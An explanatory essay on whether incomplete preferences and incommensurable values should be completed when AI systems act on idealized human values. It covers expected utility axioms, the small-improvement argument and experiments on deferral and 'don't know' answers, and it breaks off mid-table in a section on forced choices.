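# Should incomplete preferences and incommensurable values be completed?

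## What a complete ranking is and what it means to leave options unranked

A person's preferences are complete when, for any two options, the person either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Many people's preferences seem incomplete. The philosopher Joseph Raz described someone who could have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist, and who thinks neither career is better but doesn't think they are exactly equal (the case appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*). *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gives a harsher example, in which someone must choose between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and emigrating to a country that offers material security but no political freedom.

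Expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty, requires a complete ranking, so it does not allow such cases. Anyone designing an AI system to act on an improved version of a person's values, with the errors and confusions removed, therefore has to decide whether to fill in the missing rankings too.

### Preference, indifference and gaps

Decision theorists usually start from one relation, weak preference, and define the other preference relations from it, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) does. A person weakly prefers X to Y, written X ≽ Y, when they regard X as at least as desirable as Y. Their attitude to any pair is determined by whether X ≽ Y and whether Y ≽ X.

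| Is X ≽ Y? | Is Y ≽ X? | Attitude |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Strict preference for X |
| No | Yes | Strict preference for Y |
| Yes | Yes | Indifference: X and Y rank exactly equal |
| No | No | Preferential gap |

The definition of a gap follows *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022), a book-length defence of the standard axioms. A gap is easy to confuse with indifference, since in both cases the person has no reason to object to a coin toss. But if one option is improved slightly, a person who was indifferent will always prefer it, while a person with a gap may still leave the two options unranked.

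Whether a person's preferences can have gaps depends on what "preference" means. Many economists take preferences to be whatever a person's choices reveal. On that reading completeness is almost guaranteed, because a person who faces two options ends up with one of them. According to the encyclopedia's entry on decision theory, most philosophers and decision theorists instead think of a preference as a judgment that explains the choice. A person can choose without having such a judgment, so completeness becomes a substantive demand. The demand is fairly mild if the options are all investment portfolios, but it is much less obvious that a person ought to be able to rank two more people learning to read against two more people living to sixty. From here on, "preference" means this kind of judgment.

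### A worked case

Suppose a person is choosing how to spend the next ten years and cares about two things, looking after family and serving the public. The person scores each option on both and accepts any weight on family from 0.4 to 0.6, with the rest on public service. Let u1 be an option's weighted total when family has weight 0.6, and u2 its total when family has weight 0.4.

| Option | Care for family | Public service | u1 (0.6/0.4) | u2 (0.4/0.6) |
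|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 40 | 64 | 56 |
| B | 40 | 80 | 56 | 64 |
| A+ | 85 | 45 | 69 | 61 |
| A- | 75 | 35 | 59 | 51 |
| B+ | 45 | 85 | 61 | 69 |
| D | 58 | 58 | 58 | 58 |

The person weakly prefers one option to another when the first scores at least as high as the second on every weighting the person accepts. Each option's total changes linearly with the weight, so checking the two extreme weightings is enough.

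The person does not weakly prefer A to B, because A scores 56 against B's 64 on u2. Nor does the person weakly prefer B to A, because B scores 56 against A's 64 on u1. The pair therefore falls in the last row of the earlier table. Both options score 60 at equal weights, but that is only one of many acceptable weightings, and indifference would require equal totals on all of them. The person can compare A and B on family alone or on public service alone, but has no verdict on the two taken together.

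### What completeness adds to the other axioms

The usual case for ranking options by a single number rests on a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944. It concerns lotteries, meaning options that yield various outcomes with known probabilities, and it uses four axioms:

- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the person weakly prefers at least one to the other.
- Transitivity: a person who weakly prefers X to Y, and Y to Z, weakly prefers X to Z.
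- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, does not change the order between them.
- Continuity: preferences do not jump when probabilities change by a tiny amount. No outcome is so bad that a person would refuse even the smallest chance of it for a modest gain. People do, after all, cross the street to pick up a ten-dollar bill.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a person's preferences satisfy all four axioms exactly when there is a utility function, a rule giving each outcome a number, such that the person ranks lotteries by expected utility. Expected utility is the average of the outcomes' numbers, weighted by their probabilities. The function is unique except for the choice of zero point and unit.

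An example from the encyclopedia's entry on decision theory shows how the numbers are assigned. Someone prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has a utility of 0 and Cardiff has a utility of 1, Bangkok's utility is the chance of Cardiff that makes the person indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a gamble between Cardiff and Amsterdam. If that chance is 3/4, Bangkok has a utility of 3/4.

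The method works only if such a point exists. Someone with incomplete preferences might prefer Bangkok when the chance of Cardiff is below 0.6, prefer the gamble when that chance is above 0.8, and leave the two unranked in between. The method then can't assign Bangkok a single number.

Completeness rules out only gaps, so preferences can be complete and still inconsistent. Gustafsson describes a coffee drinker who cannot taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, and in those cases prefers less sugar. The drinker can taste the difference between one lump and three, and prefers three. These preferences are complete because they cover every pair, but they form a cycle and so violate transitivity.

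A ranking can also be transitive but incomplete. Economists often rank states of society by Pareto dominance, on which one state is better than another if it is better for somebody and worse for nobody. This ranking is transitive, but it leaves two states unranked when one is better for some people and worse for others.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern were not certain about the completeness axiom, conceding that "one may doubt whether a person can always decide" between two alternatives. They thought a theory without the axiom was possible, though more complicated and less satisfactory, but did not work one out. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok later did so in *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (2002), which keeps independence and a form of continuity but replaces the single utility function with a set of them. One can therefore drop completeness without giving up the rest of the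 theory. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok also doubt that completeness is as basic to rationality as transitivity, and cite several economists who argue firmly that it is not.

Many philosophers would agree, because they think rationality governs the judgments a person has and does not require a judgment about everything. Most decision theorists do ask for something weaker, an idea they take from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey. They say preferences should be coherently extendible, meaning that it should be possible to fill the gaps without breaking any of the other rules.

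A completion is a ranking that keeps every preference the person has and adds a comparison for every pair of options they left unranked. In the worked case, any fixed weight on family strictly between 0.4 and 0.6 yields a completion. Extendibility requires only that some completion exist, so a person can satisfy it without adopting one.

### Incommensurable and incomparable

Gaps are a feature of a person's preferences. Philosophers have separate words for the corresponding feature of the options' value, but they disagree on how to use them, and the encyclopedia's entry on incommensurable values describes several usages. Some writers call two things incommensurable when one can rank them but cannot measure how much better one is. For example, oatmeal may clearly be a better breakfast than cereal, but not by any measurable amount. Raz uses the word in a stronger sense, to mean that neither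 thing is better and they are not equally good, and he uses "incomparable" to mean the same. James Griffin also calls two values incommensurable when any amount of one, however small, outweighs any amount of the other. Such values can still be completely ranked, so his usage covers a different subject from gaps.

From here on, two options are incommensurable when neither is better and they are not equally good. They are incomparable only when no positive comparison holds between them. Incomparability is the stricter condition if options can compare in some other way, as the philosopher Ruth Chang argues they can through a relation she calls parity.

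Incommensurable options and preferential gaps often occur together, but either can occur without the other. A person may prefer the clarinet even if the two careers are incommensurable, and a patient may have no preference between two treatments even though one is better.

### Idealizing a person's values

Idealizing a person's values means working out what the person would value with better information, clearer reasoning or more reflection. An AI that idealizes acts on the result, which may differ from what the person asks for. The best-known proposal of this kind is coherent extrapolated volition, which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky introduces in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond. Fred asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would follow his request but wouldn't help him, because he would have asked for box B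 if he had known where the diamond was.

The full proposal applies the same idea to humanity. The AI would act on what people would wish if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish to be, and had grown up further together, but only to the extent that these extrapolated wishes converge. Yudkowsky presents this as a starting point that the extrapolated wishes could later replace, and says in the essay that he might scrap the idea within a year.

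*Position* (2026) takes the same general approach, aiming AI at an idealized target instead of revealed preference, but it objects that Yudkowsky's version cannot be used to determine what is correct until someone has solved the entire extrapolation problem. *Positive Alignment* (2026) differs on a point more relevant here, because it does not assume that human flourishing extrapolates to a coherent endpoint.

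Fred's case is easy because a fact settles it. Suppose instead that Fred is the person in the worked case, with option A in one box and option B in the other, and he knows exactly what is in each. Telling him more about the boxes will not help. Further reflection might lead him to a verdict, or he might think for years and still find neither option better.

Yudkowsky has measures for extrapolations that go badly. "Spread" is how unpredictable a person's extrapolated wish is, and "muddle" is how much it contradicts itself, as when someone would not want a banana if given one but would complain if not given one. A stable gap in someone's ranking involves neither. If Fred would predictably and calmly decline to rank A and B, his extrapolated attitude is clear, and it contains no ranking of the pair.

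This is awkward for an AI that chooses by maximizing expected utility. A utility function gives every option a number, and any two numbers are either equal or one is larger, so a single utility function cannot represent Fred's attitude. The designer can fill the gap in the ranking or build a system that chooses in some other way. Yudkowsky leans towards caution about filling in what the extrapolation does not supply. His AI should leave options open and wait for people to decide where humanity's course is unpredictable, and an early version should stop or call a programmer instead of guessing if the extrapolation becomes too chaotic. But those instructions are for spread and muddle, and it is not obvious that they apply to a gap that waiting would never close.

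### Repair or distortion

Defenders of completion see a gap in a ranking as something still to be filled. Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues (2009), in *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model*, consider a policymaker who begins without settled preferences and reasons towards them. "Well-defined preferences are the goal, not the data", they write. Their main reason is that the policymaker will eventually make a decision. If the theory doesn't cover cases that good arguments can't settle, people's actual decisions in those cases may violate even basic requirements such as transitivity.

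They compare the situation to a court's. A criminal court can leave guilt unproven because the law supplies a default, acquittal, but a civil court has no obvious default and must still find for one side. Gustafsson goes further and argues that rationality requires completeness, since a person with gaps in their preferences may make a series of individually reasonable trades and end up with something worse than they could have kept for free. If that is right, an idealization that leaves A and B unranked has stopped too early. A wiser version of the person would have settled how much family counts against public service, and the AI would be repairing the person's values by settling it.

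The first of these arguments directly covers only gaps in a ranking that come from missing knowledge about the world. The policymaker in Gilboa and colleagues' model has a well-defined utility function and lacks only probabilities. Extending the conclusion to someone who knows all the relevant facts but whose values don't rank the options takes a further argument. The model also keeps the incomplete ranking, for choices the decision maker can defend to any reasonable person, and adds a complete one for choices that nobody can show to be mistaken.

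On the opposing view, a gap in someone's ranking is part of what they value, so filling it misrepresents their values. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that an AI should preserve incomplete preferences, because otherwise it will reliably push towards some outcomes over others before people have formed any preference between them. They have in mind systems that steer people into particular careers, or societies into particular structures, because a designer's formula ranked those highest.

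In the worked case, a small change in the weight on family reverses the ranking. With a weight of 0.55, A beats B by 62 to 58. With 0.45, B wins by the same margin, and with 0.5 the two tie. The person hasn't endorsed any of these rankings over the others, but an AI that adopted the first would favour family every time the choice came up.

*The Specification Trap* (2025) makes a more general form of the objection. It draws on the political philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who held that values such as liberty, equality and mercy have no common measure. Anyone who builds a single scale for them must weight them arbitrarily, switch between orderings in a way that violates transitivity, or leave some out.

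The same paper also identifies what is probably the main difficulty with leaving options unranked, which is that the system still has to choose one action. It can apply a hidden weighting, which in effect completes the ranking. It can choose arbitrarily, though the paper expresses doubt that the system would then still be following the person's values. Or it can ask a human every time, which is not feasible for a system that makes a very large number of decisions. Leaving A and B unranked may describe the person more faithfully, but the person will still end up with one of them, so somebody has to specify how that choice is made.

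## How to tell an unranked pair from a tie

One way to tell an unranked pair from a tie is to improve one option slightly, which is called sweetening. This always breaks a tie but may leave an unranked pair unranked. Philosophers call the reasoning behind this test the small-improvement argument. Raleigh (2023), in *The argument from small improvement is a red herring*, describes it as a much-discussed reason for rejecting completeness but says it doesn't work on its own.

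The idea of improving one of two apparently tied options first appears in Leonard Savage's 1954 book on decision theory. Raleigh traces the argument itself to the philosopher Ronald de Sousa, who in 1974 imagined a woman with no preference between her virtue and $1,000. Everyone prefers $1,500 to $1,000, so if she were truly indifferent, she ought to prefer $1,500 to her virtue. She doesn't, and de Sousa chose to call the alternatives incomparable. Raz applied the same kind of test to careers in 1986. Chang's 2002 version takes a legal career and a philosophical career, neither better than the other, and adds $1,000 to the lawyer's salary. The raise does not seem to make the legal career better than the philosophical one.

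Stated for preferences, the argument has four premises:

1. The person prefers neither A to B nor B to A.
2. The person prefers A+, a slightly improved version of A, to A.
3. The person does not prefer A+ to B.
4. Anyone who prefers A+ to A, and is indifferent between A and B, must prefer A+ to B.

If the person were indifferent between A and B, premises 2 and 4 would imply that they prefer A+ to B, which contradicts premise 3. So the person is not indifferent. Premise 1 also rules out a preference either way, so the pair is unranked.

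The first three premises describe one person's attitudes, which an interviewer can check by asking. Premise 4 is a principle about how attitudes must fit together, and the argument depends mostly on it. It is called PI-transitivity, for "preferred" and "indifferent", and it follows from the transitivity of weak preference.

Some versions of the argument seem not to need premise 4. In one version, Messerli and Reuter (*Hard cases of comparison*, 2016) assume that A and B are equal, substitute one for the other in premise 3, and derive a contradiction. Raleigh replies that "equal" here means indifference, not identity. Freely substituting one tied option for another is a substantial principle, and it entails PI-transitivity. This reply seems right, so the argument can't avoid premise 4.

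### Running the test

In the worked case, B scores 56 on u1 and 64 on u2. In the table, both of A's scores rise or fall by the same amount.

| Change to both of A's scores | u1 | u2 | Compared with B |
|---|---|---|---|
| -9 | 55 | 47 | B preferred |
| -5 | 59 | 51 | Unranked |
| 0 | 64 | 56 | Unranked |
| +5 | 69 | 61 | Unranked |
| +9 | 73 | 65 | A preferred |

The five-point sweetening gives A+, which beats A on every weighting but still trails B on u2 by 61 to 64. The first three premises therefore hold. With eight points, the improved option ties B on the weighting least favourable to it and beats B on all the others. With more than eight, it beats B on every weighting. If the weight were fixed at 0.5, where A and B tie, a hundredth of a point would be enough for the improved option to beat B.

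The two options stay unranked over a range about 16 points wide. When family has weight w, A's total minus B's is 80w − 40, which runs from −8 to 8 as w goes from 0.4 to 0.6. The width is the spread in the weights, 0.2, times 80, the sum of A's 40-point lead on family and its 40-point deficit on public service. A wide range may mean the person is very unsettled about how family compares with public service, or only that the two options are very different. If the person narrowed the weights to between 0.49 and 0.51, the range for the same two options would be 1.6 points.

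The range need not be symmetrical. Against D, which scores 58 on everything, A needs only two more points to be preferred, but it would have to lose six for the person to prefer D. The width also depends on which of A's scores the sweetening raises. If only A's family score improves, A needs 20 extra points to beat B, because each of those points counts for 0.4 under the least favourable weighting. If only its public service score improves, it needs a little over 13.

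Messerli and Reuter imagine Steve, who would choose a legal career over an artistic one if it came with two extra holidays, and Sandra, who would need six. Their answers are hard to interpret because Sandra's comparison of the careers may be rougher than Steve's, or she may just care less about holidays. Messerli and Reuter suggest looking at the pattern across many people. If the careers are strictly incomparable, they argue, people who value holidays more should need fewer of them, whereas rough comparability predicts little or no such correlation.

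The worked case casts doubt on the second prediction. A and B are at least roughly comparable there, since enough sweetening lets us rank them. But the number of holidays needed is eight divided by what each holiday adds to A's totals, so it falls as holidays matter more, and a negative correlation would fit either view.

A sweetening can also be too large. If an interviewer began by adding nine points to A, the person would choose it, and the interviewer might wrongly record the original pair as a tie. Starting small and working up reduces this risk, but a preference for the sweetened option only sets an upper limit on the size of the gap, so no finite improvement can confirm that two options were exactly tied.

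### Giving up transitivity instead

Raleigh's main objection is that the argument can be reversed. Suppose we keep the first three premises but assume completeness instead of PI-transitivity. The person must then prefer A, prefer B or be indifferent, and premise 1 excludes the first two, so the person is indifferent. But the person also prefers A+ to A and does not prefer A+ to B, so PI-transitivity fails. The three answers that seemed to show that A and B are unranked are equally consistent with a tie in someone whose preferences are not transitive.

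In some cases that is the more natural reading. Take the coffee drinker who prefers three lumps of sugar to one but cannot taste a difference of one lump, and suppose the drinker is indifferent between cups that taste the same, rather than preferring the one with less sugar. Let A be a cup with one lump, B a cup with two and A+ a cup with three. The first three premises all hold, yet no values compete, and it would be odd to say the drinker cannot rank the cups.

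Sweetening each option in turn distinguishes this case from the worked one. Suppose the drinker notices any difference above some fixed size, and let B+ be noticeably sweeter than B. If A has at least as much sugar as B, then A+ is noticeably sweeter than B. Otherwise, B+ is noticeably sweeter than A. So the drinker has a preference in at least one of these comparisons. In the worked case, neither comparison yields a preference, because A+ scores three points lower than B on u2 and B+ scores three points lower than A on u1. An inability to notice small differences in a single quantity can't produce that pattern.

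A defender of completeness could still insist that A and B tie in the worked case and that ties are not transitive. The test therefore needs an independent reason for keeping transitivity.

Money pumps are the standard reason for thinking intransitive ties a worse fault than gaps, but they do not show this. Someone who holds A+ could swap it for B and then B for A, never acting against a preference, and end up with something worse than they started with. They could make these swaps whether B is tied with A and A+ or unranked against them. *Money-Pump Arguments* offers pumps in support of both completeness and transitivity. Raleigh notes that pumps against intransitive preferences are meant to force the agent into a loss, while pumps against gaps show at most that the agent may incur one. However, the first kind assume completeness, so they cannot help anyone choose between completeness and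 transitivity.

Appeals to the meaning of "better than" are not decisive either. The philosopher Larry Temkin has argued that an option's value may depend on which alternative it faces. If so, options have no fixed values that would guarantee transitivity, and a relation might be "better than" without being transitive. *Rational Intransitive Preferences* (2022) also treats transitivity as a constraint only in some cases. Raleigh cites John Broome's view that ordinary language supports transitivity but not completeness, and a more recent argument by Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl that it makes preferences necessarily complete.

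Messerli and Reuter found that, in hard cases, a significant majority of people violate a condition stronger than PI-transitivity. Under this condition, if A+ is better than A, and B is not better than A, then A+ must be better than B. The person in the worked case violates it even though their weak preferences are transitive, because "not better" covers gaps as well as ties. The finding is what one would expect if people have gaps, so it need not count against transitivity.

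Raleigh leans weakly towards keeping transitivity because it is closer to the ordinary idea of rational choice, and cites the economist Robert Aumann's 1962 remark that completeness is "perhaps the most questionable" axiom of utility theory. There is also a practical reason to keep transitivity. Someone acting for another person wants to know about ties mainly because tied options are interchangeable. If A+ beats A but not B, then A and B are not interchangeable, and calling them tied would be misleading.

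But this dispute has limited bearing on whether to complete a person's values. A single utility function would have to give A and B the same number, and give A+ a number higher than A's but no higher than B's, which is impossible. Giving up either completeness or transitivity means giving up the function, so the reverse argument does not help a designer who wants to keep it.

Denying that a fully rational person could give those three answers would help a defender of completion. Donald Regan, a philosopher who defends complete comparability, denies this. Raleigh reports Regan's view that the person should judge only that they are uncertain which relation holds between the options. The defender probably needs a reply like this, which requires an argument that every apparent gap is really uncertainty about a ranking that already exists.

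### Whether the premises conflict

Johan Gustafsson and Nicolas Espinoza raised a different objection in 2010. As an essay in *Essays on value, preference and freedom* describes it, there may be reasons to believe each premise of the argument, but those reasons conflict, so they don't give anyone a reason to believe all the premises together. Suppose one timetable gives a train's departure time and another gives its platform, but each has a note that the other is out of date. A traveller has some reason to believe the time and some reason to believe the platform, but no good reason to believe both.

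A conflict is most likely between the judgments about the case and PI-transitivity. Premise 3 is attractive because a small improvement doesn't seem enough to decide between two very different options. Premise 4 is that a small improvement always decides between tied options. Someone who finds the reason for premise 3 compelling, and doesn't yet know whether A and B are tied, has some reason to doubt premise 4.

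Carlson (2011), in *The Small-Improvement Argument Rescued*, replied that modifying one of the premises avoids the conflict. The worked case also suggests that the conflict is not inevitable, because a single fact about the person supports every premise. The person prefers an option only when no acceptable weighting counts against it. This rule makes their preferences transitive and explains why A+ fails to beat B. But the example assumes the gap from the start, so it shows that the premises can all be true for one intelligible reason, not that they are true of any actual person.

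### Other small changes, and the threat to rational choice

*Small amendment arguments* (van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens, 2025) shows that an improvement is one of three changes that can serve as a test. Each would yield the same conclusion, and the paper works out exactly which assumptions each one requires. In every case, the person starts with no strict preference between A and B.

| Change to A | What the person then reports | What the inference to a gap requires |
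|---|---|---|
| Small improvement | The new option is not preferred to B | PI-transitivity |
| Small worsening | B is not preferred to the new option | IP-transitivity: if X ties with Y and Y is preferred to Z, X is preferred to Z |
| Neutral change | The new option is preferred to B, or B to it | II-transitivity: if X ties with Y and Y with Z, X ties with Z |

These conditions are necessary and sufficient for the three options involved. In the worked case, A- provides the second test, because it is worse than A on every weighting but B is still not preferred to A-.

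The third test is whether a strict preference appears when one option is swapped for another that the person likes equally. In an example from van Hees and colleagues, a music lover has no strict preference between a Bob Dylan concert and a Wagner opera, and is indifferent between that concert and one Dylan gave the next night, but strictly prefers the second concert to the opera. This can't happen if the person's weak preferences are fully transitive, because someone who is indifferent between the concerts and prefers the second to the opera would also have to prefer the first to the opera. A preference that appears after a neutral swap is therefore a sign of intransitivity, even if the person also has a gap in their preferences.

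van Hees and colleagues also give a weaker version of the argument, which shows that there is a gap somewhere among the three options without saying where. It needs only Suzumura consistency, named after the economist Kotaro Suzumura. This condition forbids a loop of weak preferences that contains a strict one. Suppose A and B do tie, and the person prefers A+ to A. If the person also weakly preferred B to A+, the three would form such a loop, so the person cannot. Premise 3 rules out a preference for A+ over B. That leaves A+ and B unranked, and the gap has moved from one pair to another.

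This partly answers Raleigh, since someone who rejects full transitivity may still want to rule out such loops. But it won't persuade a determined defender of completeness, because Suzumura consistency and transitivity are equivalent for complete preferences.

Van Hees and colleagues think the small-improvement argument doesn't threaten justified choice, though it has troubled many philosophers who think such a choice requires a complete ranking. The person's answers in the argument are always compatible with a ranking that is complete and acyclic, meaning it has no loops of strict preference. Such a ranking guarantees an option at least as good as every other. If the ranking is instead incomplete but Suzumura consistent, the person can still choose by a somewhat weaker standard.

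Suppose the person must choose from A, A+ and B. If B ties intransitively with both A and A+, then A+ and B are both optimal. If B is instead unranked against both, then A+ and B are both maximal, meaning that no available option is strictly preferred to either. In both cases the person may choose A+ or B but not A.

This reassurance applies only to a single choice. Van Hees and colleagues hold that Suzumura consistency excludes money pumps because it excludes loops containing a strict preference. But it does not forbid swapping A+ for B and then B for A, since both swaps are between unranked options. Whether a person with unranked options should fear such a sequence is a separate question.

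### Larger improvements and the meaning of a positive result

*Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) observes that defenders of incomplete preferences typically hold that a large enough improvement on some dimension will often settle an unranked pair. But if the person in the worked case accepted every weight from 0 to 1, no improvement in A's family score alone could rank A above B, because one acceptable weighting would give family a weight of 0.

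Andreou (2021), in *Incomparability and the Huge-Improvement Arguments*, asks whether cases in which even a huge improvement to one option doesn't settle the comparison make a better argument for incomparability. Andreou thinks there is a way around this argument too, though it seems more promising at first because it is hard to describe such options as roughly equal. If any options are incomparable, Andreou suggests, the interesting feature lies within at least one of them, which resists being classed as positive, negative or even fairly neutral overall.

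A positive result on the small-improvement test is good evidence against a tie, provided that the person's preferences are transitive and the result holds when each option is slightly improved in turn. An AI system should then not assign the two options the same value. But the result does not show that the options are incomparable. The philosopher Rabinowicz explains that when Chang compares Mozart with Michelangelo, she uses the test to show only that the two are not equally good. Chang thinks they are still comparable, because they are on a par.

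The test also doesn't show why the person has no ranking. *How It All Relates*, a thesis on value comparisons, sets out four possible explanations: the person lacks information, the word "better" is vague, the options are incomparable, or they are on a par. *The small improvement argument* (2008) says the test cannot distinguish vagueness from incomparability. A system that records a permanent gap after every positive result may therefore keep some gaps that a single missing fact would have closed.

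## How to collect preferences so that gaps are not hidden

Suppose the person in the worked case must pick either A or B, and picks A. They may prefer A. Or they may have picked A because it came first on the page, since they think the two are exactly equal, have no ranking of them, or don't know enough about them to say. The choice looks the same in every case. Danan (2005), in *Dissertation Abstract*, notes that choices reveal preferences straightforwardly if one assumes that the preferences are complete. Without that assumption, an observer needs more information than the choice to tell these cases apart.

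Developers usually train language models on choices of this kind. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) describes the procedure. A language model produces two answers, and a person says which is better. Developers use many such judgments to train a reward model that predicts which answers people will prefer, and then adjust the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The person generally has no way to say that the two answers are incomparable, so every comparison enters the data as a preference.

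Economists have tried several formats that give people another way to respond. The table shows what each would record for someone comparing A with B.

| The person's attitude | Must pick one | May pay to postpone | May leave it to chance | May say "equal" or "don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers A | A | A | A | A |
| Indifferent | Either | Either, without paying | Either, or chance | "Equal" |
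| Has a gap | Either | May postpone | May choose chance, even after a small improvement | "Don't know" |
| Lacks information | Either | May postpone | May choose chance, even after a small improvement | "Don't know" |

These formats can separate a gap from a tie. But the last two rows are identical, so none of the formats can separate a gap from missing information without a further question.

### Paying to postpone

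Someone who is indifferent between two options has no reason to pay to postpone the choice, because either will do. Danan and Ziegelmeyer (2006), in *Are preferences complete?*, used this idea in an experiment with lotteries, letting participants postpone their commitment at a small cost. They concluded that preferences are "significantly incomplete". Karni and Vierø (2022), in *Comparative Incompleteness*, report that Danan and Ziegelmeyer measured incompleteness as the range of sure payments that a person can't rank against a lottery, divided by the difference between the lottery's two prizes. If a lottery pays €20 or nothing and someone can't rank it against any sure amount from €6 to €10, the measure is 0.2.

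Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues (2022), in *Choice, deferral, and consistency*, ran two experiments with real goods at the University of St Andrews. Participants saw all 26 possible menus of two to five headsets from a set of five. The headsets cost about the same but differed in ways that made them hard to compare. For example, one was a basic model from a famous brand, and another was a wireless model from a little-known brand. One group had to choose from every menu. The other could answer "I'm not choosing now" and choose at the end, for a fee of £1 in the first experiment and 50p in the second. Changing an earlier choice cost £4 in the first experiment and £6 in the second. One participant in four won a headset and paid any fees due.

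Participants who were free to postpone choosing were generally more consistent when they did choose. Most of those who postponed departed from the standard model mainly by postponing, and seldom by contradicting themselves. A model of transitive but incomplete preferences fitted most of them better than a model of complete preferences. In *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, Nielsen and Rigotti (2022) report that 35% of participants used the option.

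Costa-Gomes and colleagues acknowledge that postponing a choice doesn't by itself show that someone's preferences are incomplete. In the first experiment, participants could try the headsets on before their final choice, so some may have paid £1 for information. The second experiment offered no trial, but participants might still have hoped to learn something by thinking longer. Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025), in *Difficult Decisions*, add that people may postpone because their preferences are unstable or because they like to keep their options open.

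### Leaving the choice to chance

In *Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty*, Cettolin and Riedl (2015) gave participants 21 choices between two urns, each holding 100 red and black balls. Participants didn't know the proportions in the first urn. They knew those in the second, which went from all red to all black in steps of five balls over the 21 choices. Each time, participants could pick an urn to draw from or let a fair random device pick it for them. A ball of their chosen colour won €15.

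This design includes a sweetening test. Each row changes the known urn's chance of winning by five percentage points, so a person who is indifferent in one row should have a preference in the next. Yet about half of the participants chose the randomizer more than once. Hardly anyone did so in a control experiment that compared lotteries with a safe payment, so it is unlikely that participants were careless or could not notice small differences.

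They may still have wanted the randomizer for its own sake. A person with complete preferences can prefer a mixture of two uncertain prospects to either one because the mixture is a hedge. Cettolin and Riedl (2019), in *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*, therefore asked participants in a later version of the study to pay to keep the mixture. Someone who wants the mixture should be willing to pay something for it, but someone who chose it only to avoid ranking the urns need not be. Nielsen and Rigotti attribute some of the randomizing to incomplete preferences and the rest to a liking for the mixture.

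Halevy and colleagues try to rule out hedging more directly. Their participants bet on which of two shapes is larger. For each bet, they state the known chance of winning the same prize that they consider equivalent, as either a single number or a range. They can also let chance decide which of the two bets they get, and set the probability of each. Suppose someone gives a range of 45% to 55% for both bets and sets each probability at one half. Halevy and colleagues show that even very general models of complete preferences with a taste for hedging can't produce this combination. Many answers in the experiment fitted ordinary expected utility, but those that didn't often did not fit the more general complete models either.

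This is probably the clearest evidence that some gaps are real, but these are gaps in belief. Everyone in the experiment prefers more money to less, and measuring the shapes would show which is larger. The same is true of the urns. These studies show that people can lack a ranking and act accordingly, but they provide little evidence about someone who knows all the facts and still can't weigh family against public service.

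### Asking directly

Nielsen and Rigotti gave people more answers than usual. They recruited 639 Americans online and asked them to compare gambles on whether a dictionary's word of the day would be a verb. A gamble might pay $14 if the word was not a verb and $2 if it was. Participants compared 25 gambles with each of two reference gambles. Each time, they could rank either gamble higher, say that they ranked the two "exactly the same", or say "I don't know how I rank" them. They also answered the same 50 questions in a forced version, where they had to rank one gamble higher.

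To give people a reason to answer carefully, Nielsen and Rigotti used the answers to estimate each person's preferences, and paid some participants according to what the estimate implied about gambles they had not compared. They left "don't know" answers out of the estimate. Halevy and colleagues object that this scheme does not guarantee that answering honestly is in a participant's interest, and Nielsen and Rigotti concede that they can't rule out manipulation in theory. Still, the answers look mostly honest. For instance, when participants stated a preference, they made the same choice 86% of the time in the forced version, where they received the gamble they picked.

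In all, 39% of participants said "I don't know" at least once, but those participants did so for only 3.3 of the 50 questions on average. The answer made up 2.1% of comparisons with one reference gamble and 3.3% with the other. When Nielsen and Rigotti told new groups the exact probabilities, the share of participants who used it was almost the same, at 37%. Most of these gaps therefore seem to concern how much risk a person wants to take, which makes them more like gaps in values than the urn results are.

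Several checks suggest that people used "exactly the same" and "I don't know" differently. When a gamble was paired with itself, 93% ranked the two the same and fewer than 1% said they didn't know. People tended to answer "exactly the same" when gambles were similar and "I don't know" when they were very different. "I don't know" was also the slowest answer, at 10.5 seconds compared with 8.8 for a preference. People therefore probably didn't use it to save effort, although the difference in time is only marginally significant.

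The rate depends heavily on the question, so no single figure describes how incomplete people's preferences are. In another test with 200 people, Nielsen and Rigotti hid some payoffs or obscured them with algebra, and 76% said "I don't know" at least once. They found similar variation when they surveyed other experiments. About 10% of participants were undecided in a 1980s study in which the experimenter then chose for them, while 87% reported being unsure at least once in a study that let them mark a range of doubt. Nearly all of this work also uses small sums of money or consumer goods, so applying the 3% rate to choices between careers or political systems would be risky.

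### What forced answers look like

Benavoli and colleagues model what happens when a person with a gap has to choose anyway. The person has two utility functions, u1 and u2, and no ranking when they disagree. Forced to choose, the person gives u1 a weight w and u2 the remaining weight, and picks the option with the higher total. The weight is not quite the same each time. It varies around a typical value t, and varies less the larger a number s, the strength. Let Δ1 and Δ2 be the amounts by which option x leads option y on u1 and u2. When s is large, the probability that the person chooses x is approximately

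Φ( [tΔ1 + (1 − t)Δ2] / [τ |Δ1 − Δ2|] ), where τ = √(t(1 − t)/s).

Here τ is roughly the standard deviation of the weight, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts a number of standard deviations into a probability. This result is the paper's Lemma 4. The numerator is x's utility advantage under a single utility function, tu1 + (1 − t)u2. The formula therefore has the same form as a standard model of a noisy chooser, who has one utility function and sometimes picks the worse option by mistake, so a person who has made no mistakes looks like someone who makes them regularly.

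In the worked case, let the weight on u1 vary around 0.55 with a strength of 100, so that τ is about 0.05. (This is a weight on u1, which itself gives family 0.6. The typical weight on family is 0.51.)

| Forced choice | Lead on u1 | Lead on u2 | Weighted lead | How often |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 8 | −8 | 0.8 | About 84% |
| A+ over B | 13 | −3 | 5.8 | Almost always |
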